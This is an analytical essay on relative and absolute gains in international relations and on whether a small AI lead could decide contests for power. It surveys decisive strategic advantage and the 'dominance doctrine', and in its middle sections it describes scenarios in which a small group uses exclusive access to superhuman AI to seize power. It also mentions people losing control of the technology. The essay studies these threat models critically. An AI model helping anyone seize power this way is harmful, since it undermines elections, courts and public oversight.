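# Relative and absolute gains from AI in contests for power

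## The debate over relative and absolute gains in international relations

An absolute gain is how much better off an actor is than before, whatever happens to others. A relative gain is how much an actor's position improves compared with a rival's. In the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued over whether governments pursue absolute or relative gains, and how far this limits cooperation between states. The distinction also applies to AI, which can raise output and improve health everywhere and still change who wins a war, an election or a market, because these contests reward whoever is ahead. Writers on AI disagree about how much this matters. Some think a small lead could decide who holds power. Others see AI as a normal technology that spreads only as fast as human organizations can adopt it. A third group expects shared gains so large that actors would have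 much less reason to compete.

If two countries, A and B, each produce 100 units of goods a year, and AI raises A's output to 210 and B's to 200, B gains 100 units in absolute terms but loses ground in relative terms, because A now produces 5 percent more. For most uses of output, the absolute gain matters more, since B's citizens can eat better and get better medical care whatever happens in A. Relative gains matter more when both countries put their output into a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as a fight over a fixed piece of territory or a single seat in parliament. If each country spends a tenth of its income on an army to fight over a disputed province, both armies roughly double but the province stays the same size. The doublings cancel out, and the effect of AI on the contest depends on how much A's 5 percent advantage is worth in that kind of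 fight.

The source of A's edge matters too. A may have a private lead, meaning an AI capability that it can use at the time of the contest and its rivals cannot. Or both countries may have equally good AI but differ in diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into wide and effective use. A is then ahead because its firms, ministries and army started using the same tools sooner.

### Waltz, Keohane and Grieco

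The debate began with a claim of the realist school, which holds that states must look after their own survival because no government stands above them, a condition realists call anarchy. Kenneth Waltz gave the claim its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wrote that when two states could both benefit from a deal, a state that feels insecure must ask "Who will gain more?" and not only whether both will gain. If the gain splits two to one, the state with the larger share may use it for a policy meant to damage or destroy the other. Uncertainty about each other's future intentions is enough to hinder cooperation, even if neither government has hostile plans today.

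Waltz was writing about insecure states, and the harm he feared depended on how a state later used its gains. A neighbor's greater wealth does no damage until the neighbor buys weapons with it, or credibly could.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted most realist premises but rejected realism's pessimism. He argued that self-interested states under anarchy can still cooperate where their interests complement each other, and that international institutions help them do it. His main tool was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on how universities teach this debate, illustrates the game with simple numbers. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player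 loses 10. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players lose 5 each when they could have lost 1 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that another round follows with probability p, and that a player who is betrayed once never cooperates again. Cheating then gains a player 1 point now but loses 4 points in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good as cheating once p reaches 0.2. Institutions can change this calculation. Keohane and Martin (1995) write that they can supply information, reduce transaction costs and make promises more credible. Keohane argues that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation only where states want "positional goods" such as status, which one state can have more of only if another has less.

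The realist reply came from Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, who argued that Keohane and his allies had left out the main obstacle. They had treated cheating as the problem. A state may trust its partner to keep every promise and still turn the deal down, because the honest operation of the deal leaves the partner stronger. States, in his phrase, are "defensive positionalists": they may not crave first place, but all of them fear that others will move up. He put this into a formula for how a state values a deal:

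U = V − k(W − V)

U is the utility of the deal to the state. V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and W − V is the gap in the partner's favor. The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to that gap. At k = 0 the second term disappears and U = V, which describes the state in Keohane's theory, interested only in its own payoff. Grieco held that k varies with circumstances but is always above zero, even between allies. He compared it to the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, an index of how much one state fears another.

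Suppose a deal gives A 60 and B 40, while no deal gives both nothing. For B, the deal is worth 40 − k(60 − 40), or 40 − 20k. At k = 1 the deal is worth 20, and B accepts. At k = 2 it is worth zero, and B refuses at any higher k, even though refusing means giving up 40 units. In general, the side that gains less refuses when k is larger than V/(W − V), its own gain divided by the gap. In the opening case, where AI brings B 100 and A 110, the threshold is 100/10, so B would prefer a world in which neither side had the technology only if k were above 10.

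A small transfer can make a deal like this acceptable. At k = 3, B rejects a 60–40 split, but a transfer of 3 units from A changes the split to 57–43, which B values at 43 − 3 × 14 = 1, just enough for B to accept. Grieco gave real examples of such payments. Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry, which helped to draw Norway toward the proposed Nordek economic union in 1968–70. Special subsidies brought Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System.

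The coefficient also makes cooperation harder to sustain in Keohane's repeated game, even when both players gain equally from cooperating. Cheating once puts the cheater 10 points ahead, and a player with a positive k values that lead. With the payoffs above, the minimum chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.2 at k = 0 to about 0.73 at k = 1 and 0.84 at k = 2. Cooperation therefore survives only between states that expect to deal with each other for a long time.

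The formula does not quite match Grieco's verbal account. It raises a state's utility for a gap in its favor as much as it lowers it for an equal gap against it, so A in the example values its 60 units at 60 + 20k. This describes a state that likes being ahead, whereas a purely defensive state would ignore favorable gaps and apply k only when W is larger than V. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found another mismatch. Grieco wrote that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more. Lieshout set V at 25, W at 60 and k at 0.7. The partner gains 35 units more, yet U = 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state joins. Lieshout considered this a defect in the equation, but it seems fairer to fault the verbal rule, which does not allow for degrees.

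His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a state should compare a deal with what would happen without one, and it is often wrong to assume that neither side would then gain or lose anything. A country facing certain destruction by a third power will join an alliance on terms it resents, however much its ally gains. Likewise, refusing a lopsided technology deal protects a state's position only if refusal stops the rival from gaining.

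### Why a state would care about the gap

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) offers an explanation of where k comes from. It uses a game in which states care only about their own final payoffs, so in Grieco's terms k is zero from the start. The states first decide whether to cooperate. Later, either may use force, and the odds of victory depend on how the earlier gains were divided. Fighting itself reduces a state's payoff. Before deciding whether to cooperate, each state works out whether its partner would later find an attack worthwhile.

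A hypothetical example of the 60–40 deal shows the mechanism. A and B each start with 100 units. In a war, the winner takes everything both sides own, and each side loses c units by fighting.

Without the deal, the two sides are evenly matched. An attacker has a 50% chance of winning 200 units but loses c units by fighting, so it can expect to end up with 100 − c on average. That is less than the 100 units it keeps by not attacking, so neither side attacks.

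With the deal, A holds 160 and B holds 140. Suppose this advantage gives A a three in four chance of winning a war. If A attacks, it can expect three quarters of the combined 300, minus its losses from fighting, c. That is 225 − c, compared with the 160 it already has, so A attacks if c is below 65.

B anticipates whether A will attack. If c is below 65, signing the deal would lead to a war in which B expects 75 − c, less than the 100 it has without a deal, so B refuses. If c is above 65, A would not attack, so B signs and keeps its 140.

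An observer who did not know about c would conclude that B was obsessed with relative gains in the first situation and indifferent to them in the second, even though B's preferences never changed. Powell concluded that realists and their critics had been describing the same states under different constraints, and had mistaken the difference in constraints for a difference in motive. The 2024 essay reports his analogy with economics, where economists assume that a firm maximizes profit under both monopoly and perfect competition, although it behaves differently in each. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, allowed that Grieco's formula might serve as a "reduced form", a single equation that summarizes a deeper mechanism. Such an equation may hold for a particular situation, but it does not hold for every one.

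This example depends heavily on A's three-in-four chance of winning. If that chance only matched A's share of the total, 160 out of 300, an attack would yield 160 − c on average, so any positive cost of fighting would leave A worse off than not attacking. The incentive to attack therefore depends as much on how steeply the odds rise with a small advantage as on the cost of fighting.

Realists can reply, using ideas already in Waltz, that nobody knows how great the losses from fighting will be in ten years. A state that accepts a deal favoring its rival while war would be ruinous may be behind when a new weapon lets states fight with few losses, and it cannot then take the deal back. The prospect of heavy losses today therefore reduces the concern about relative gains but does not remove it.

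Later theory added that rivalry drains resources even when deterrence works. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that can limit their military competition only up to a point, because a state that disarms too far tempts the other to attack. Spending on deterrence makes the status quo less valuable to a state and war slightly more attractive, so its rival has to arm more. This can arise even when neither state is uncertain about whether the other wants its territory.

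Another objection concerns what states bargain over. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* takes up R. Harrison Wagner's 2007 argument that the goods worth fighting for are divisible, and that dividing a fixed good can only produce relative gains. Its example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which confirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962. China kept what it held, and India settled for less than it wanted. Any goodwill that followed was a separate benefit. The argument is a useful correction to talk of "win-win" outcomes, which usually confuses such benefits with the division itself. It goes too far if it makes all gains relative, since trade and technology do enlarge the total. But a government can still lose a disputed province while its economy grows, because growth on both sides does not settle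 who gets the territory.

### More than two states

The discussion so far has involved two actors, and Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the obstacle to cooperation depends largely on there being only two. When two states care only about relative gains, their relationship is zero-sum and they have nothing to agree on. A third state of similar size weakens this obstacle, because two states that cooperate may gain unequally, but both gain relative to the one that stays out.

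The most extreme version of B cares only about relative standing, which it measures as its own gain minus the average gain of all other states. If A is the only other state, B's score from the 60–40 deal is 40 − 60 = −20, so it refuses. If there is also one outsider that gains nothing, the average gain of the others falls to 30, B's score becomes +10 and it accepts. With nine such outsiders, the average is 6 and the score is +34. In general, such a state accepts whenever its partner's gain is less than n − 1 times its own, where n is the number of states. Snidal also inferred that a state that stays out while its rivals cooperate falls behind all of them, so the fear of relative loss becomes a reason to join.

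The weak point is the averaging, because states do not fear all others equally. If B gives four fifths of its attention to A and one fifth to everybody else, its score is 40 − 0.8 × 60 = −8, and it refuses no matter how many outsiders there are. The states also have to be comparable, because a hundred small countries do little to dilute a rivalry between two very large ones. Snidal himself treated the two-power world as the case where relative gains matter. Grieco contested the analysis and Snidal replied in a 1993 exchange in the *American Political Science Review*.

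Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that the result about the number of states depends on two inaccurate implicit assumptions, one of which concerns comparing gains in absolute amounts. If a deal brings 10 units each to a country of 100 and a country of 1,000, the gap between them stays the same in units, but the smaller country grows by 10 percent and the larger by 1 percent. Whether the larger country has lost ground depends on whether differences or ratios determine the outcome of the next contest.

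### Evidence from governments

Grieco, a realist, wanted a hard test of realism. If anarchy makes states care about who gains more, they should care even in economic dealings among rich, allied democracies, where realists would least expect it. Histories of European integration gave him some support. The plan for an Economic and Monetary Union broke down in 1972–76 after Britain, France, Ireland and Italy came to believe that they carried too much of the burden and that West Germany gained too much. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, then came to support it as it grew more confident of getting a satisfactory share of the gains from trade with Sweden.

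In these cases, as throughout the literature, it is hard to tell why a government complains about a partner's share. It may fear the partner's growing strength, or it may simply want more for itself, and both motives lead to the same hard bargaining. Telling them apart requires a case in which a government gives up something of its own to hold its partner back.

In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno examined whether concern for relative gains shaped the United States' response to Japanese industrial policy in the late 1980s. Japan was an ally whose firms were overtaking American ones. Mastanduno compared three industries: fighter aircraft, commercial satellites and high-definition television. Officials and legislators publicly worried about Japan's relative advance in all three. The government acted on that worry in aircraft and satellites. It reopened its agreement with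 Japan to develop the FSX fighter jet together, seeking more of the work for American firms and protection for the technology it was sharing. In television, the administration declined to back an industrial program. The international position was the same in each case, so the difference had to come from within the American government, specifically which agencies made the decision and how committed they were to free markets.

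The FSX dispute is hard to reconcile with a narrow reading of Powell. Nobody in Washington expected war with Japan, so on that reading k should have been close to zero. Either officials were thinking about bargaining strength and industrial capacity in a more distant future, or domestic firms were using a patriotic argument to seek protection. Three cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

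Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) examines trade between countries that later went to war: Britain and Germany before 1914, and the United States and Japan before 1941. In each pair, at least one government had good reason to see the other as a future opponent. Trade mostly continued until war was close, even though fear of relative gains should have stopped it. The United States restricted scrap metal exports only in 1940 and cut off oil in 1941. This result fits Snidal's argument, because there were several great powers in both periods, and a country that stopped selling to a rival would often have lost the business to a third country. The influence of exporters and the optimism of governments could also explain it. In either case, concern about relative gains was weaker in practice than Grieco's verbal rule implies.

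### Evidence from citizens

Experiments, unlike case studies, can vary the other side's gain while holding one's own gain fixed. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for choice*, tested the assumptions of both schools this way and found that neither describes people in general. The weight participants gave to relative gains varied with their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Many followed another rule, such as equal shares. Some went by relative gains when there was something to win and by absolute gains when there was something to lose, so k, if it describes these people at all, changes with the framing of the choice.

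For *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. They varied whether Americans, people in the partner country, or both would gain or lose from a trade policy. Respondents put the welfare of Americans first. Those who saw relations between countries as highly competitive also preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt the partner to one that helped both. In Grieco's formula, this preference is a positive k applied to a gap in one's own favor, an attitude he had said realism does not need to assume.

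*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* reports a later experiment, conducted during the trade war between China and the United States, with partly contrary results. People wanted their country to gain more than its partner when both were gaining, but other considerations offset that wish when the partner was losing. The study found no general desire to make a neighbor, or even a rival, poorer. The two results are compatible if only a minority with a strongly competitive outlook wants the partner to lose, as Mutz and Kim's own analysis suggests.

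Public opinion is also an imperfect guide to policy. A respondent considering a hypothetical trade deal is not responsible for defense and has no secret estimate of what the partner would do with the money. The experiments show that voters can reward leaders who promise to come out ahead, but they do not measure a government's k.

### What the debate settled and what it left open

By the mid-1990s, the question of whether states seek relative or absolute gains had lost much of its standing. Keohane and Martin called relative gains a "muddled question", and after Powell, few could still maintain that states have a fixed preference for one kind of gain. Their concern for relative gains varies with conditions that researchers can look for: whether a rival could turn its gain into force or leverage, what the rival would lose by using it, and how many other states have comparable power. Powell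 also made the dispute researchable by treating the degree of concern as the thing to explain. As long as each school assumed a motive and derived behavior from it, no observation could decide between them.

None of these studies estimates k for a particular state facing a particular rival, or measures how much of an economic or technical gain a government can convert into strength before its rival catches up. For a technology that raises both output and military power, that conversion is the main thing to measure.

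The theory also came out of the study of war, where states choose whether to attack and the expected losses can deter them. In Powell's game, the weaker side can stop worrying about the gap when fighting would bring heavy losses. A party or company that falls slightly behind lacks this protection because it has to compete anyway. Elections take place on a fixed date, whether or not anyone feels strong enough to win, and firms compete for customers every day.

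## The case that a small private lead can decide who holds power

Some writers on AI argue that whoever has slightly better AI at the right moment could end up in power, even if AI leaves everyone better off and spreads slowly through the economy. No single work contains the whole argument, but in its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Some contests reward rank. A parliamentary seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, and the runner-up gets nothing.
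2. Rank depends on the gap between rivals and not on their level. If AI makes both campaigns twice as persuasive, the stronger one is still ahead.
3. Diffusion can raise everyone's level without closing the gap.
4. One army unit, campaign or firm can win a contest by using a capability well, even if the rest of society has barely adopted it.
5. A winner can use its victory to make the next one likelier, for example by rewriting election law, taking territory or buying more computing power.

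If all five premises hold, a private lead that lasts only as long as one contest can affect who holds power long afterward. It is hard to dispute that parliamentary seats are awarded by rank, or that rank depends on the gap between competitors. These two premises leave open how large the gap must be to outweigh luck, which has to be worked out mathematically for each kind of contest. Most of the disagreement is about the other three.

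The premise about single organizations matters because people who expect AI to change the balance of power slowly usually cite slow diffusion. An election campaign can use AI without waiting for hospitals, schools and ministries to reorganize around it, which may take decades. The campaign needs only a few dozen people who can use the new tool skillfully by polling day. Slow diffusion can even help it, because the rival campaign may be slow to adopt AI.

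However, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* that the value of AI performance depends on what else its owner has, such as products, customers and access to markets. A system that raises user engagement by 5 percent earns far more for a company with a billion users than for one with a thousand. Likewise, a campaign with a better model still needs candidates, money and volunteers. The premise is most convincing for an organization that was already a serious contender before it had the AI.

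### How capabilities can spread without closing the gap

Pilz, Heim and Brown first made the argument in its present form in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They took their main concepts from Tucker and colleagues' work on data and applied them to compute, the computing power used to train AI models.

Training costs fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips provided more computing power per dollar, and better algorithms needed fewer operations to reach the same result.

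Pilz and colleagues combine the two causes in a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts the dollars into a compute budget b, counted in operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the budget into performance p, a direct measure such as accuracy on test data:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Compute efficiency, the combined function f_c, rises over time because both of its parts improve. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment each year, so small developers can do what only large ones could do before. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance each year, so large developers also move forward and progress does not necessarily level the field.

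Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. To add hypothetical numbers to their example, suppose the three spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 1 point of performance. Suppose also that efficiency improves a hundredfold each period, which adds 2 points for everyone.

| Period | Large investor | Company | Individual |
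|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

If finding security flaws in software takes 9 points, nobody can do it in period 0. The large investor can do it in period 1, the company in period 2 and the individual in period 3, as the price of reaching 9 points falls from $1 billion to $1,000. The capability spreads widely, but the gaps between the three don't change. By the time the individual can find the flaws, the large investor has 14 points and may have capabilities that nobody else has.

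The gaps stay constant here because of the numbers in the example. The model guarantees only that the order stays the same, provided everyone has the same compute efficiency and more spending always buys more performance. Tucker and colleagues had already concluded that in markets where only being first counts, an efficiency gain that everyone shares doesn't affect who wins.

Pilz and colleagues' examples of zero-sum competition are lawsuits; algorithmic trading, in which a slightly faster trader can exploit tiny market inefficiencies; and entertainment, in which companies compete for a fixed amount of attention. They conclude that leaders in such fields may continue to dominate with only a marginal advantage. They add that the market can still grow, so a leader's outsized share need not make everyone else poorer.

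This conclusion does not follow from the equations, which model performance but not the probability of winning. A slightly better legal AI, for example, will not win a hopeless case. The equations support the premise that the gap can remain as AI spreads, but they cannot show how much the gap affects who wins.

The gap can also narrow, for example when performance has a ceiling. If nobody in the example could exceed 12 points, the company would catch up with the large investor in period 3 and the individual would catch up in period 4. Programs that read handwritten digits came close to such a ceiling in the early 2000s, with over 99 percent accuracy. But a small gain near a ceiling can be valuable. Tucker and colleagues calculated that a system with a success rate of p completes p/(1 − p) tasks on average before its first error. Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore raises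 that average from 99 tasks to 999.

The model also assumes that all developers benefit equally from efficiency improvements. In practice, large developers often discover these improvements first and keep them secret. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind its GPT-2 model in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. In the example, a secret algorithm that made training ten times as efficient would add a point to the large investor's lead. Leaks and theft reduce such a lead, as does a developer's decision to publish a model's parameters, the numbers that others need to run it themselves.

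The outcome of a contest also depends on who can use the leading model. If its developer rents it to anyone who pays, two opposing law firms can use the same system, and neither has a private lead. The gap that Pilz and colleagues describe becomes a private lead only if the developer withholds the model, sells it to only one side, or competes itself.

Later work adds a reason a small gap might grow on its own and describes situations in which a leader would want to keep its best system private.

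### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages that would enable an actor to achieve complete world domination. A far smaller private lead can decide an election or a battle.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group, summarizes Bostrom's argument that an AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of the next project. Whether it gets that far ahead depends partly on how fast AI is improving. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead. If progress accelerates, a project that starts only slightly behind could be far weaker than the leader when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly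 all intellectual work.

People usually expect such acceleration because AI could take over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a "dominance doctrine", reconstructed from statements by researchers and company heads. In this doctrine, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the leader's better systems produce still better ones faster than its rivals can, and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and can disable its opponents while suffering little harm itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds this view. He wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and he thought a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

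A country might reach the same position without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, considers economies whose growth speeds up over time, so that an initial lead keeps getting bigger. Suppose country A produces 105 units and country B produces 100. If both grow at the same steady rate, A's lead stays at 5 percent. But suppose each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, starting at 10 percent a year for B and 10.5 percent for A. After five years, A produces 221 units and B produces 200, a lead of about 10 percent. After nine years, A produces about 1,900 and B produces 1,000. B stays about six months behind A, but six months of growth makes a bigger difference as growth speeds up. No real economy could follow this formula for long, since it makes A's output infinite within ten years.

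In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a technical lead does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it usually earns more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter replied that the team would only have to match a strategic part of the economy, such as the world's armies. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

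His calculation counts strongly against a small team that starts from nothing, but much less against a large state. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple its production to match the rest of the world combined, provided the others' output did not grow.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage more demandingly than earlier work did, as a state's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, partly because the leader would have to make retaliation tolerable, and nuclear deterrence is meant to keep it intolerable.

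They also argue that believing in such an advantage is dangerous even if the belief is mistaken, because a government that expects a rival to gain one may attack first. The rival could promise restraint, but a state that planned to break the promise would make it too. Breaking a promise usually damages a state's reputation, but that loss is small compared with what the state could gain by dominating all others. The weaker state in Powell's game faces the same difficulty when it considers a deal.

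### Exclusive access inside a state

Contests for power also take place within countries. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the most extreme kind. People who try to seize power illegally normally need many helpers, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse or warn others. Advanced AI could do much of this work instead. The paper describes exclusive access to AI as one route to a coup. In this scenario, a few senior people in an AI company or a government get sole use of systems with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks, and use them to gain power until they can take over.

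The danger arises because nobody else has these systems. If the legislature, the courts and rival companies had equally capable AI, they could use it to uncover the plot, protect their computer networks and answer the plotters' propaganda. The plotters' AI would be as powerful as before in absolute terms, but it would no longer put them ahead. The paper therefore recommends that AI projects share their frontier models, the most capable at the time, with several independent parties.

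An AI-assisted coup fits the premises unusually well. National adoption hardly matters, because a single office can use the capability. The winners also gain control of elections, courts and other people's access to AI, which can make their next victory much more likely. Comparisons between countries would not reveal the danger, because a country could be level with every foreign rival while a few of its officials were far ahead of everyone else at home.

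The plotters would still need armed force. As long as human soldiers and police hold the weapons, a group with better AI has to persuade, deceive or disable them. The risk therefore depends partly on how much of their work the armed forces have handed over to machines. The lead in this scenario is also small only in the sense that the plotters may be just months ahead, since their systems can do things that nobody else's can.

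### Would a small lead be enough?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the argument at several points. They oppose the view that a state should race its rivals to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people in every intellectual field.

Their main doubt is whether being first would bring dominance. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Progress may be continuous, with no single step that confers dominance. To dominate, a leader might have to be at level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15. Supporters of racing seem to assume instead that a leader at some level N can dominate a rival at level N − 1.

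This objection challenges the second premise's assumption that a small gap is enough. It is a good objection to the claim that being one step ahead brings a decisive strategic advantage. It has less force against the claim that being one step ahead can decide a close election, because the winner needs only one more vote than the loser. A series of narrow wins could add up to lasting power, but only if each win makes the next more likely.

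Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the third premise, that the gap will stay open. They cite the view that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up, because more computing power and data bring diminishing returns. Followers can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation) or steal the model itself. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only level 5 keeps out the most determined state attackers.

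Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that continuous progress does not always leave rivals close behind. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Forethought essay cites his argument that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If AI made a country's research 100 times faster, a secret that took six months to leak would reach rivals the equivalent of 50 years late. The argument applies better to ideas that spread gradually than to the theft of a finished model, which would give the thief everything the model could do on the day of the theft. The thief would still need the computing power and skill to run and improve the model.

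Rivals can also act before a lead becomes decisive, for instance by sabotaging or bombing data centers. This casts doubt on the fifth premise, because the leader may never get to use one success to secure the next. But rivals can respond only to a lead they know about, and a group planning a coup would try to hide its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very rapid AI progress makes it more likely that people will lose control of the technology, in which case no government or company would hold the advantage. Automated AI research, which is the best reason to expect a small lead to grow, is therefore also a reason to doubt that the leader would benefit.

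They use a table of payoffs to show how these doubts change a state's incentives. On the view they oppose, a state gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because dominance is doubtful, and the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The difference is that a state no longer gains by racing when its rival holds back.

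Their remaining objection is that the number of weapons still matters. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that states would quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, a better model may improve the plan for an attack, but military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how quickly AI can help manufacture them.

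This objection applies to the fourth premise, that one organization can win without broad adoption. It is strong for a long war, where victory depends on factories and supply lines across the whole economy, but much weaker for a cyberattack, a trading strategy or an advertising campaign, which a small team can carry out mostly with software.

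## The normal-technology view and what it says about rivalry

The objection that military strength depends on numbers and factories is part of a broader argument that a better AI model changes little until people and organizations have learned to use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades, and reject the idea that AI is a separate species that may escape human control. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they expect it to spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did and think people can and should stay in charge of it.

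Some passages in the essay suggest that it considers only how society as a whole fares and overlooks who gets ahead of whom. But other passages do address relative gains, as does a later paper that applies the same framework to lawsuits, where two sides compete.

### Why effects lag behind capabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion often also requires organizations, habits and laws to change. A sudden breakthrough in methods can leave the later stages as slow as before.

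Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they organized, hired and trained workers.

Progress is slower still where mistakes can cause serious harm. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems through practice,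 but this took over two decades because letting the cars learn from crashes would have been too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access from use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but by the estimate they cite, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Their restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), adds that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had been using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first one came out. Both figures are dated, but the number of people with access is still a poor measure of how much serious work they do with it.

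The restatement reduces the thesis to the causal claim that many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Each step gives governments, firms and individuals a chance to intervene. The claim does not depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to hold even if AI systems learn to improve their own design, since many of the limits on what those systems can do are external.

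Their more recent work gives more weight to how much AI may change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They still think that human and organizational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. They also announce a nonprofit, STABL, which will study, among other things, how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks.

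Automated AI research matters for rivalry because it is the main reason to expect a small lead to grow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges in a footnote that the whole normal-technology thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

### Whose power?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about superintelligence concentrates on the wrong property. They care less about how intelligent an AI system is than about its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". An extremely capable system may still have little power if its owners give it no access to money, machinery or important networks. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to limit a system's power, whereas people who fear superintelligence usually try to give it good aims, because they doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power.

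*AI as Normal Technology* includes a chart showing humanity's power growing as technology improves. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. The chart treats humanity as one actor, which is reasonable if the worry is losing control of machines.

Defining power as the ability to modify one's environment is much less useful for studying rivalry. Suppose two countries on the same river both learn to build a dam in one year instead of ten. Each can now modify its environment more easily, so both have gained power by this definition. But which country gets the water may depend on who builds first. The definition doesn't account for that, because it measures what the older debate called absolute gains.

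The discussion of arms races has a similar limit. *AI as Normal Technology* defines an arms race as competitors deploying ever more powerful AI "with inadequate oversight and control". The danger is that careless firms will drive out careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this has happened in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, and that regulation can stop it by making firms bear the cost of their accidents. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader, while Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its license and fell behind.

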